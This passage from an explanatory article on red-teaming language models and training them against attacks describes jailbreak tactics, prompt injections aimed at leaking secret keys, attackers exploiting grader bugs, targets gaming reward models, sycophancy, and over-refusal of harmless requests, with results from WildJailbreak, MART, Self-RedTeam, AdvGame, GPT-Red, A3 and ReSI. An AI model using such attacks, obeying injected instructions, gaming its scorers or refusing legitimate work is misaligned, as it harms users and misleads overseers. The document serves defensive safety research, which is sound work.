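In another case, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders. They generated 50 images per prompt and labeled the genders by hand. A single image of a female secretary isn't a failure, but 50 out of 50 might be, and a judge that scores responses one at a time can't detect that pattern.

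Several of these cases involve ordinary users who mean no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when such a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most safety research assumes an attacker.

### Reproducing, merging and grouping findings

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that causes a failure once may not do so again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that the average rate at which refusal decisions flipped between runs rose from 7.8% at the lowest randomness setting to 19.4% at the highest tested. A single run agreed with the result of repeated runs 92.5% of the time. The study recommends at least three samples per prompt.

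Three samples per prompt can show that a failure is common, but not that it is rare. A prompt that causes a failure one time in 20 will usually cause none in three samples, though the failure still matters if thousands of people send similar prompts. It makes sense to record each prompt's failure rate instead of discarding prompts that don't cause a failure on the second try.

The record should contain enough for someone else to check the finding. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that stores each finding with a severity rating, a score for how fully the target complied, the prompt and response, the attack method and the scoring method. Each finding also links to the whole conversation, which reviewers need when the harm builds up over several turns.

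The next step is to merge duplicates, including attacks that use the same trick in different words. Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, had a language model write a definition of each jailbreak tactic it found, then grouped tactics with similar definitions. They ignored the names because tactics with very different names often had the same definition. This reduced 105,438 tactics to 5,688 groups.

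Grouping attacks by likely cause is harder because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues concede, testers have little insight into why a given prompt works. The practical way to find out is to change one thing and rerun the test. Microsoft's team found that a model that accepts images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when similar instructions appeared in an image. This suggests a gap in the safety training for images, which more text examples may not close.

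A similar check works for jailbreaks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. In those cases the disguise caused the failure. A model that also answers the plain request hasn't learned that it should refuse, so it needs different examples.

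Some attacks succeed because of flaws outside the model, which model training cannot fix. For example, Microsoft's team broke into internal resources of a video-processing product through an outdated software component. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

### Choosing the desired response

After a successful attack, developers have to decide what the model should have done. If it agreed with a wrong sum, it should have given the right one. For a harmful request, a refusal is often not the best response, even though it is the obvious one.

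*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training on refusals teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent instead of the danger of its own answer. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance but refused a blunter request for the same information.

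OpenAI's newer method trains the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. A safe partial answer keeps to general information and leaves out details that would help someone cause harm. Asked how car thieves work, for example, the model may give an overview of well-known methods. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for each answer is:

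r = h × s

Here h is a score for helpfulness and s is a score for safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a good alternative. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a safe overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

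The formula allows some trading of safety for helpfulness. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation and a safety score of 0.7 would get an overall score of 0.7, higher than the overview's. The method therefore depends on the safety scorer giving low enough scores to violations that matter.

In a comparison of models that differed only in their safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new method did slightly worse on openly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think those extra failures were probably less severe. On a set of biology prompts, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many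 other ways, so the safety training may not explain the whole gap.

If the model refuses the whole task whenever it meets a hidden prompt injection, it fails the user, and anyone who can edit a web page can stop it from working. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.6 to ignore the injected instruction and finish the original task. This training requires that the task still be possible after the attack. For example, when OpenAI's attacker replaced an image in a search result, the new image had to preserve the facts needed to answer the user's question.

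Many pairs in public preference-training datasets do not combine a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a filter for this combination kept only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs from two widely used datasets. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers and often both were unsafe. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Training on pairs with an unsafe preferred answer makes a harmful answer more likely, and training on pairs with a safe rejected answer can make a good answer less likely.

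### Why harmless look-alikes belong in the data

If every role-play prompt in the training set ends in a refusal, the model can reduce its training error by refusing all role play. To prevent this, developers add prompts that look like attacks but ask for something harmless, and pair them with helpful answers. The style of the prompt then no longer predicts the right response, so the model has to base its response on what the prompt asks for.

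The helpful answers can come from the model itself. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) sampled four answers to each look-alike prompt and kept one that wasn't a refusal. This worked for 91% of the prompts with an 8-billion-parameter model. The method drops the other 9%, which the model refused all four times. Those prompts probably include the worst cases of over-refusal, and training on them would require answers from another source.

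Harmless look-alikes are useful for agents too. *StepSafe* (2026) adds 512 unsafe sequences of agent actions found by red teaming, each paired with a harmless look-alike.

### The WildJailbreak dataset

Jiang and colleagues built a large public dataset, WildJailbreak, around this idea. They collected jailbreak tactics from two sets of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, rather than inventing them. They ran prompts from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged through Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the ones that drew harmful answers, about 16,850 in all. After reading about 200 of these, they defined 35 tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to find more.

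The real prompts used an average of 6.3 tactics each. Samples from three existing safety training sets averaged about two, so those sets provided little training against elaborate jailbreaks.

WildTeaming, their attack system, combines several of these tactics to rewrite a plain harmful request as a jailbreak. One filter removes results that have drifted off topic and another removes those that are no longer harmful. WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts with responses, of four kinds:

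- 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote across 13 risk categories. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals for them that also warn the user and suggest alternatives.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill pests at home, with helpful answers.
- 82,728 jailbreak versions of the harmful requests. Each uses the refusal written for its plain version.
- 78,706 harmless requests rewritten with the same jailbreak tactics, with helpful answers.

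The harm filter agreed with human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of jailbreak-style ones. Some of the prompts it marked harmless may therefore be harmful, and training on their helpful answers would teach the model to comply. The researchers also did not check whether each training prompt worked on the model they were going to train. The tactics had worked on Tulu2-7B, but the finished prompts are plausible, unconfirmed attacks.

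To test the dataset, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples with refusals removed. They then trained other versions with various kinds of safety data added. The full WildJailbreak mixture used 50,000 examples of each kind. Lower is better in every column of the table. The first three columns give the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful response, and the last gives the share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the model refused.

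| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak test attacks | Older jailbreak templates | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Existing public datasets | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and jailbreak | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain prompts only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
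| Jailbreak-style only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

The model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. An over-refusal test with plain prompts would have missed this almost completely, because the same model refused only 10.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on the full mixture.

The harmless examples may also have improved safety. The model trained only on harmful prompts was more than twice as vulnerable to the older templates as the one trained on all four kinds. It may have learned to refuse prompts that look like the attacks in its training data, which would help little against a different style of attack, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

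Training on plain harmful requests did little against WildJailbreak's attacks, and after training on jailbreaks the model still failed to refuse many plain requests, so it needed both kinds of example. Training on the existing public datasets made it slightly worse at refusing plain requests. Jiang and colleagues suspect the cause is the problem described above, that a preferred answer may be better than a bad alternative without being good. Those datasets did help against the older templates, but they included prompts from the same collection as the templates.

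General ability changed little. With the full mixture, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 49.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, but fell from 35.0% to 33.0% on a school mathematics test and from 45.0% to 42.4% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The score for multi-turn chat rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10.

More safety data helped, with diminishing returns. The test attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time after training on 20,000 WildJailbreak examples and 1.7% of the time after training on 200,000. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the dataset is still in use. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its initial harmful requests from WildJailbreak.

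### How much training data each failure should get

Training data and computing time are limited, so developers have to decide which findings matter most. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible impact, which depends on where the model is used. The same model's errors do far more damage when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

Severity ratings often combine how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Yuan and colleagues use four levels, from negligible to high. Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming services, rates cyber findings by what the user asked for and how much closer the response brought them to causing harm. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders score the request before reading the response, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent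 question look malicious. A working vulnerability scanner is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if they named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

The simplest way to divide the training data is to give every category the same amount. Another is to weight each category by exposure (how often people make such requests), failure rate and severity. Here is an invented example with 3,000 training examples to divide:

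| Category | Requests a month | Failure rate | Severity | Equal share | Failure rate only | All three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 100,000 | 2% | 5 | 1,000 | 353 | 2,000 |
| Help with malware | 2,000 | 10% | 20 | 1,000 | 1,765 | 800 |
| Help with weapons | 20 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 882 | 200 |

If every category gets an equal share of the training examples, bad medical advice, which causes 2,000 failures a month, gets as many as help with weapons, which causes one. The shares also depend on how the taxonomy is divided. Splitting malware into three categories would give it three times as many examples as medical advice, even though the risk hadn't changed.

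Weighting by failure rate alone, much as HARM's repair of Zephyr did, ignores how often each failure comes up and how much harm it does, but it's still useful for a second round of training. After the full WildJailbreak training, the model answered none of the test requests about chemical and biological weapons or harassment, but still answered 17% of those about cybercrime. Adding more cybercrime examples would probably help more than adding equal numbers of examples from every category.

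Using all three factors comes closest to measuring expected harm, but the result depends heavily on the severity scale. If help with weapons scored 100 instead of 1,000, it would get about 21 examples instead of 200. Exposure figures come from past use, so they may not match future attacks if attackers change what they ask for. The failure rate counts only failures that the tests found, so a category where the attacker performed poorly can get no examples. None of the factors accounts for how many examples it takes to fix a problem.

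A reasonable compromise is to give every category a minimum and allocate the rest by weight. Red teaming can also supply examples of failures that are rare in ordinary logs. *StepSafe*'s additions increased the share of reporting faults among its unsafe examples almost eightfold.

Similar choices arise for attack methods, since one productive attacker can fill the dataset with a single type of attack. Zheng and colleagues set a separate fraction for each attack method and compare methods in short trials with equal numbers of examples. They also choose the proportions of new failures, earlier safety examples and general tasks in the mixture, so that the model doesn't lose old skills while learning to handle new attacks.

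### Keeping some findings out of training

Developers need to set some findings aside for testing before training. They should merge duplicates first, or a test prompt may be a light rewording of a training prompt. Splitting by cause or tactic gives a harder test than splitting at random, because the test then contains kinds of attack that weren't in the training data.

OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out all of its agentic coding tasks and one dataset from each broad area, such as web search. The drawback is that the model doesn't train on the strongest attacks, at least until developers have a new test set.

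WildJailbreak's test attacks were less independent. They used harmful requests that didn't appear in the training data, but the tactics came from the same 500 groups. The 1.7% success rate therefore measures how well the model resists familiar tactics applied to new requests.

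## Training in repeated rounds, by self-play and by AI agents

Attacks found in one search reflect the target's weaknesses before it was fine-tuned. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched again after fine-tuning their target, 39% of the attacks in the new archive worked, although the target now resisted nearly all the old ones. Developers can train on the new attacks too and repeat the process. Some do this in separate rounds, while others train the attacker and the target at the same time. More recently, researchers have given the findings to an AI agent that runs the training experiments.

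### Alternating attack and repair

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built an early version of the full loop at Meta. They started with about 2,400 hand-written attack prompts, each labeled by type of harm and style of attack, and held out more than 700 for testing. The attacker and the target began as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary instructions. The attacker then learned to write one seed prompt when given another with the same harm and style.

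Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives the attacks that worked in the previous round (in the first round, the seed prompts) and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. If the safety score is low, the prompt counts as a successful attack. The attacker trains on it, learning to produce it from the older attack it was modeled on.
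4. If an answer scores well on both safety and helpfulness, the target trains on the prompt with that answer.

The two updated models and the list of successful attacks pass to the next round. The successful attacks mainly train the attacker. The target trains on its own good answers, so most of its training examples come from attacks that failed. Ge and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also generating answers with a safety instruction before the prompt in the first round, and by sampling several answers to each prompt in the last round. With several samples, an attack that worked only some of the time could still supply a good answer.

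The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to the safety reward model.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seed prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

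In round 2, the attacker did slightly better than before even though the target had improved on both fixed tests. After that, the target gained the advantage. Ge and colleagues stopped after round 4 because the attacker no longer supplied enough useful training data, and they suggested adding human testers or other attack methods. This attacker's decline is little evidence of what a different one would find.

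The reward model that produced these percentages had also chosen the training data. When people judged the answers to the held-out seed prompts, they found 17.2% unsafe before training and 8.0% after it. The reward model had counted too many failures before training and too few afterward. The improvement was 85% by its scores and 54% by the human judgments. Some of the difference probably arose because the target learned to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

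Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds on the researchers' own test and barely changed on a public one. Attacks that did not adapt lost effectiveness quickly. Prompts ending in an optimized string of gibberish drew the most harmful answers in the first round, but worked much less well after one round of fine-tuning.

### The self-play objective

In self-play, training updates the attacker and the target together, so neither spends long practicing against an outdated opponent. Each model has its own objective:

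attacker: maximize E[R_A(x, y)] − β · KL_A

target: maximize E[R_T(x, y)] − β · KL_T

Here x is an attack, y is the target's response, and R_A and R_T are the attacker's and the target's rewards. E means the average over the attacks and responses that the two models currently produce. The KL terms, as before, penalize each model for moving far from its starting point. Because both models affect both averages, an improvement in one changes what the other should learn.

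The simplest version is a zero-sum game, where R_A = −R_T and whatever one side gains the other loses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a safety guarantee for this game. Suppose a harmful response gives the target a score below 0, a plain refusal gives 0, and a safe and useful response gives more. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own behavior alone. The target could always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt drew a harmful response, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so at equilibrium no prompt draws one.

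The guarantee is only as reliable as the reward model, since anything that scores at least 0 counts as "safe". Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The weakest assumption in practice is that the attacker will switch to a better prompt if one exists, because a real attacker can switch only to prompts it has found. If the attacker now uses only one kind of attack, the target may appear to have reached equilibrium while still failing against other kinds.

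### Why the target must also be rewarded for its task

A target that refuses everything satisfies the guarantee, because every response scores 0. The game therefore needs to include harmless requests, as a fixed training set does, and to penalize the target for refusing them.

Liu and colleagues give the target one reward for avoiding a harmful response and another for refusing when, and only when, the request is harmful. If each reward is worth 1 when the target gets it right and −1 when it gets it wrong, three simple strategies score as follows:

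| Target's strategy | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average, if half are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer everything | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the first reward alone, a model that refuses everything and one that refuses only harmful requests would both average 1, so training would not favor the more useful one. The attacker's outcome rewards are the exact opposite of the target's, so the attacker also earns a reward when the target refuses a harmless request. It therefore searches for over-refusal as well as harmful answers.

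### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, a single model acts as both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it takes one of 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful, and rewrites it as an attack. It then answers the attack as the defender. A harmless request should become a prompt that looks suspicious but is still harmless, and the attacker earns a small reward for keeping the original intent. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role doesn't see that reasoning.

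The researchers tried this on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks fell from 74.2% to 37.2% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 67.5% to 21.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The share of harmless jailbreak-style prompts that the models answered also fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% for Qwen and from 98.4% to 93.6% for Llama. The abstract's larger figure, a reduction in attack success of up to 95%, matches Llama's fall from 6.3% to 0.3% on plain harmful requests, which it already refused most of the time.

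Some of this improvement would have come from any safety training. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model only as a target, on a fixed set of attacks, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% after self-play. A set of older jailbreak templates succeeded about equally often against both versions (10.4% and 10.6%). Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, not counting the extra fine-tuning described below.

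The clearest benefit of self-play was more varied attacks. GPT-4o sorted the attacks into the 35 tactics that Jiang and colleagues defined for WildTeaming. An attacker trained against a frozen target used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. Self-play raised the effective number of tactics from 1.9 to 4.6, which is a real gain but still a small part of the 35.

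Playing the game also lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues raised it to 38.1% by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 prompts with the model's own earlier answers. But this fine-tuning made the model somewhat less safe, since WildJailbreak's attacks had succeeded only 27.2% of the time without it.

The private reasoning had mixed effects. Without it, Llama answered only 52.8% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted more attacks than the full version and had almost the same chat score.

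Attacks that adapt over several turns still succeeded most of the time after training. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise an attack during a conversation, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter model 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

### Giving the attacker a different goal

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both the zero-sum reward and the shared model. If the attacker gains whatever the target loses, it can score easily without exposing a safety flaw by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Sharing a model is a problem because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe, and one that has been made safe may refuse to write them.

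AdvGame uses two separate models and rewards them for opposite behaviours, instead of making the attacker's reward the negative of the target's. When the original request is harmful, the target is rewarded for steering towards safe, related information, and the attacker for getting the target to comply. When the request is harmless, the target is rewarded for complying, and the attacker for getting it to hold back. Gibberish no longer earns either model a reward. As in Self-RedTeam, the attacker's rewrite has to keep the original intent.

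The judge picks the better of two responses instead of scoring each one separately. Paulus and colleagues argue that this comparison is easier for a language model to do reliably.

They compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on two models. The first two columns of numbers show how often prepared attacks succeeded. PAIR is an adaptive attack in which a language model rewrites its prompt after seeing the target's answers.

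| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | PAIR | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 69.6% | 31.6% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 37.2% | 98.4% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 58.6% | 25.0% | 42.5% | 98.8% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 14.9% | 23.7% | 72.8% |
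| | AdvGame | 6.4% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 69.9% |

AdvGame was much more robust on all these tests. Paulus and colleagues describe the loss of compliance as slight, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama, which failed to answer 30% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. XSTest, whose safe prompts are plainer, did not show this loss. Llama's compliance there rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. XSTest had the same limitation in the WildJailbreak experiments.

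AdvGame did less well against attacks that add optimized gibberish to a prompt. These attacks succeeded 25.3% of the time against the AdvGame version of Qwen and 23.4% against the Self-RedTeam version. AdvGame's attacker stays close to readable text, so its target never trains against anything else.

An experiment on Qwen suggests that the contest between the two models mattered less to the results than other design choices. With the full method, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. That rose to 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required output format and never got better at attacking, and to 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time. AdvGame also generates its training examples with a running average of recent versions of each model, which keeps training steady. When it used only the latest versions, the attacks succeeded 49.5% of the time.

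### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI used self-play on a far larger scale to train GPT-Red, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red can test draft attacks before choosing one. It has a terminal for writing files and running code, and a tool that sends a draft attack to the target and returns the target's response with feedback from judges. OpenAI tested this setup with an attacker that had no special training. For the same number of queries, revising an attack based on earlier responses succeeded more often than making independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

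For a prompt injection hidden in outside material, a training step goes as follows:

1. The program chooses a task, a target model, a place to put the attack (such as one search result) and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red sees limited information about the task, usually including the user's last message and the text it may change. It tries out drafts on the target and submits one. The program discards the practice runs.
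3. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the target continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The target earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity checks stop GPT-Red from winning in ways that no real attacker could. Someone who controls a web page can change its text, but not how the search tool works. GPT-Red may therefore edit only one tool response or a few unprotected files, and sometimes has to keep to a set format or length. Ordinary programs and language models enforce these rules. GPT-Red does have an advantage over most real attackers, because it often sees the probabilities the target assigned to each token.

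The rewards for GPT-Red and the target are usually not exact opposites. If the attack fails but the target also fails at its task, neither earns a reward. For direct prompt injections, where the attack arrives in the conversation itself, programs check simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN, and the rewards are often opposites. For jailbreaks, a language model uses a rubric to score how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red is rewarded for raising that score, and the target is rewarded for lowering it, by refusing or by giving a safe partial answer.

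Some of the programs made mistakes, and the attackers learned to exploit them. In one exercise the target was told not to use Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI describes ambiguous cases like this as common tricks. They are false positives, like the friendly cat, but here training rewarded the attacker for finding them.

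### Many targets instead of one

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often suffered mode collapse. An attacker trained against a fixed target did well against that target but worse against others, and was also more prone to mode collapse.

OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many targets at once, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. Against one target, the attacker can settle on whichever attack works most reliably. If the targets have different weaknesses, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better by finding what each one is vulnerable to. In one test, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine frozen targets and then tried the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Many of them failed, so the attacker had been adapting to each target. The test doesn't measure how many kinds of attack it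 could produce, and OpenAI judged variety within a single task by reading examples.

OpenAI also ran smaller experiments comparing a learning attacker with fixed ones. Targets trained against the learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than targets trained against fixed attackers, even those that could query the target. The attacker produced simple attempts to override instructions early in training, and more elaborate attacks, such as text made to look like the target's own reasoning, only later. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking any given version of the target, old or new, which suggests that the attacker kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

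### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the reinforcement learning stage of GPT-5.6. It had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red on earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper but GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The improvement between models therefore reflects the whole series of attackers and every other change made between those models.

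OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on the attacks, datasets and coding tasks it had withheld from training, and on several other sets of attacks. The results vary a great deal:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Withheld attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% on every set, and 89% on the best |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of a prompt-injection contest | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
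| Attacks that people had written for that contest | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

The first and last rows are compatible because they describe very different attacks. The withheld attacks were the half that had worked most often, and GPT-5.6 had seen no attacks on coding tasks in training. A substantial share of the attacks in the hardest of these sets may still have succeeded, though OpenAI notes that labeling and scoring errors keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

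The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that an August update to the model's safety document listed higher success rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Those attacks are arguably more worrying because the user may never see them.

The perfect score against human attacks is also less impressive than it looks, because people wrote those attacks against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6. The new attempts by GPT-Red in the same contest were a harder test because GPT-Red could query the model and adapt. OpenAI ran that test without the other safeguards in its products, so the attack success rate may be lower for a deployed system.

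OpenAI also tested general ability and built tasks to detect over-refusal. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and attributes the gains to better resistance, not to needless refusals. But neither the paper nor the announcement gives over-refusal figures, which would be useful given Llama's 30% under AdvGame.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks that develop over several turns, and on jailbreaks. OpenAI also acknowledges that people may think of situations or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

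### An agent that designs the repair

All these systems use a training method that people chose in advance, and they concentrate on hostile users and documents. A different approach starts from any example of bad behavior and has an AI agent work out how to fix it.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes such an agent, built in Anthropic's fellows program. Given one example of a failure, the agent proposes a hypothesis about what kind of query causes it. It then makes small changes to that hypothesis to produce others, guided by the failure rates of earlier ones. Each hypothesis yields 20 queries that should trigger the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. Ten iterations produced roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses for each type of failure.

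In most of the sycophancy test conversations, the user rejected a correct answer, as in the multiplication example. In the harmless counterparts, the model's first answer was wrong, and the model was supposed to accept the correction. Without these counterparts, the model could learn to reject every correction.

The agent uses 70% of the material for training, 20% for validation and 10% for a harder test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses. The harder test uses separate hypotheses, which the agent picks because they are complicated or unlike the rest. This resembles splitting findings by cause, as recommended earlier, except that the same agent invented all the causes.

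The agent then fine-tunes the target repeatedly, adjusting the learning rate, the weight of each hypothesis, and the amount of ordinary training data after each attempt. It aims to bring the target's failure rate below 5% while lowering its scores on ability tests by no more than one percentage point and causing as few wrongful corrections or refusals as possible.

On the harder sycophancy test, the repaired Qwen2.5 7B model failed 5.3% of the time and was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of harmless queries. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, its sycophancy rate fell from 68.0% to 42.0%. That is a solid improvement, but the high remaining rate suggests that the agent's own tests were much easier than the outside one. The score on an outside test of political neutrality rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed.

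Fine-tuning with the same settings on an existing public sycophancy dataset raised the failure rate. The agent's data suited this model better, at least for the failures the agent was trying to fix.

The results on Llama 3.1 8B were much weaker. The settings that had worked for Qwen cut Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, from 46% to 12%. The agent avoided this drop by using ordinary data for 85% of the training mix, which left little room for corrective data. The sycophancy rate fell by just over two percentage points. Zhang, Sleight and Benton recommend adding safety data to the main post-training mix instead of applying it to a finished model.

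Anthropic has since given such agents more freedom. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose the training methods and data for ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They report that the best methods significantly reduced the failures and carried over to a held-out benchmark.

### Choosing a new recipe each round

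A3 starts with one known failure and designs one repair. ReSI, by Zheng and colleagues, starts each round with a new search for failures and then chooses a repair method afresh, because the method that worked in the last round may not suit the model it produced.

ReSI first tests the current target model with three automated attackers. One expands a pool of strategies, one refines reusable attack skills based on its failures, and one learned to attack by training alongside a defending model. ReSI then keeps only the attacks whose responses get the worst score on a five-point scale and removes exact duplicates.

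ReSI then runs short trials that pair each source of attacks with each of three training methods, using 512 successful attacks per source. One method teaches the target to critique answers and judge whether they are safe. Another, borrowed from A3, fine-tunes it on harmful requests and harmless look-alikes. The third is reinforcement learning, which rewards safe responses to harmful requests and complete, safe answers to harmless ones. ReSI uses the two best combinations for full training, with all the successful attacks from their source.

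To pass the next check, a repaired model must resist more attacks than the current target, and its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions can't fall more than three percentage points below those of the original model. If the scores were compared with the previous round's instead, a model could lose nine points in three rounds and still pass every check.

If a model doesn't pass, ReSI can add attacks from another source, additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks, or more general training data, or it can follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o proposes changes and chooses among the available options, while ordinary code runs the training and enforces the pass criteria, so the agent has much less freedom than a human researcher. The process stops when no candidate passes, or after three rounds.

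The next table shows results for four recent models. The X-Teaming columns give the share of 159 harmful goals that the attack achieved. ReSI didn't use X-Teaming in training. For comparison, the table includes A3 and MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a target together.

| Model | WildJailbreak attacks, before and after ReSI | X-Teaming, before | After A3 | After MAGIC | After ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
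| Qwen3.6 27B | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% | 64.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100.0% | 95.6% | 78.6% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% | 57.2% | 97.5% | 37.7% |
| Safin-1 | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% | 58.5% | – | 43.4% |

Zheng and colleagues also ran X-Teaming against four leading models. It succeeded on 56.7% of the goals against GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of the four, which was a higher rate than against any of the models that ReSI had repaired.

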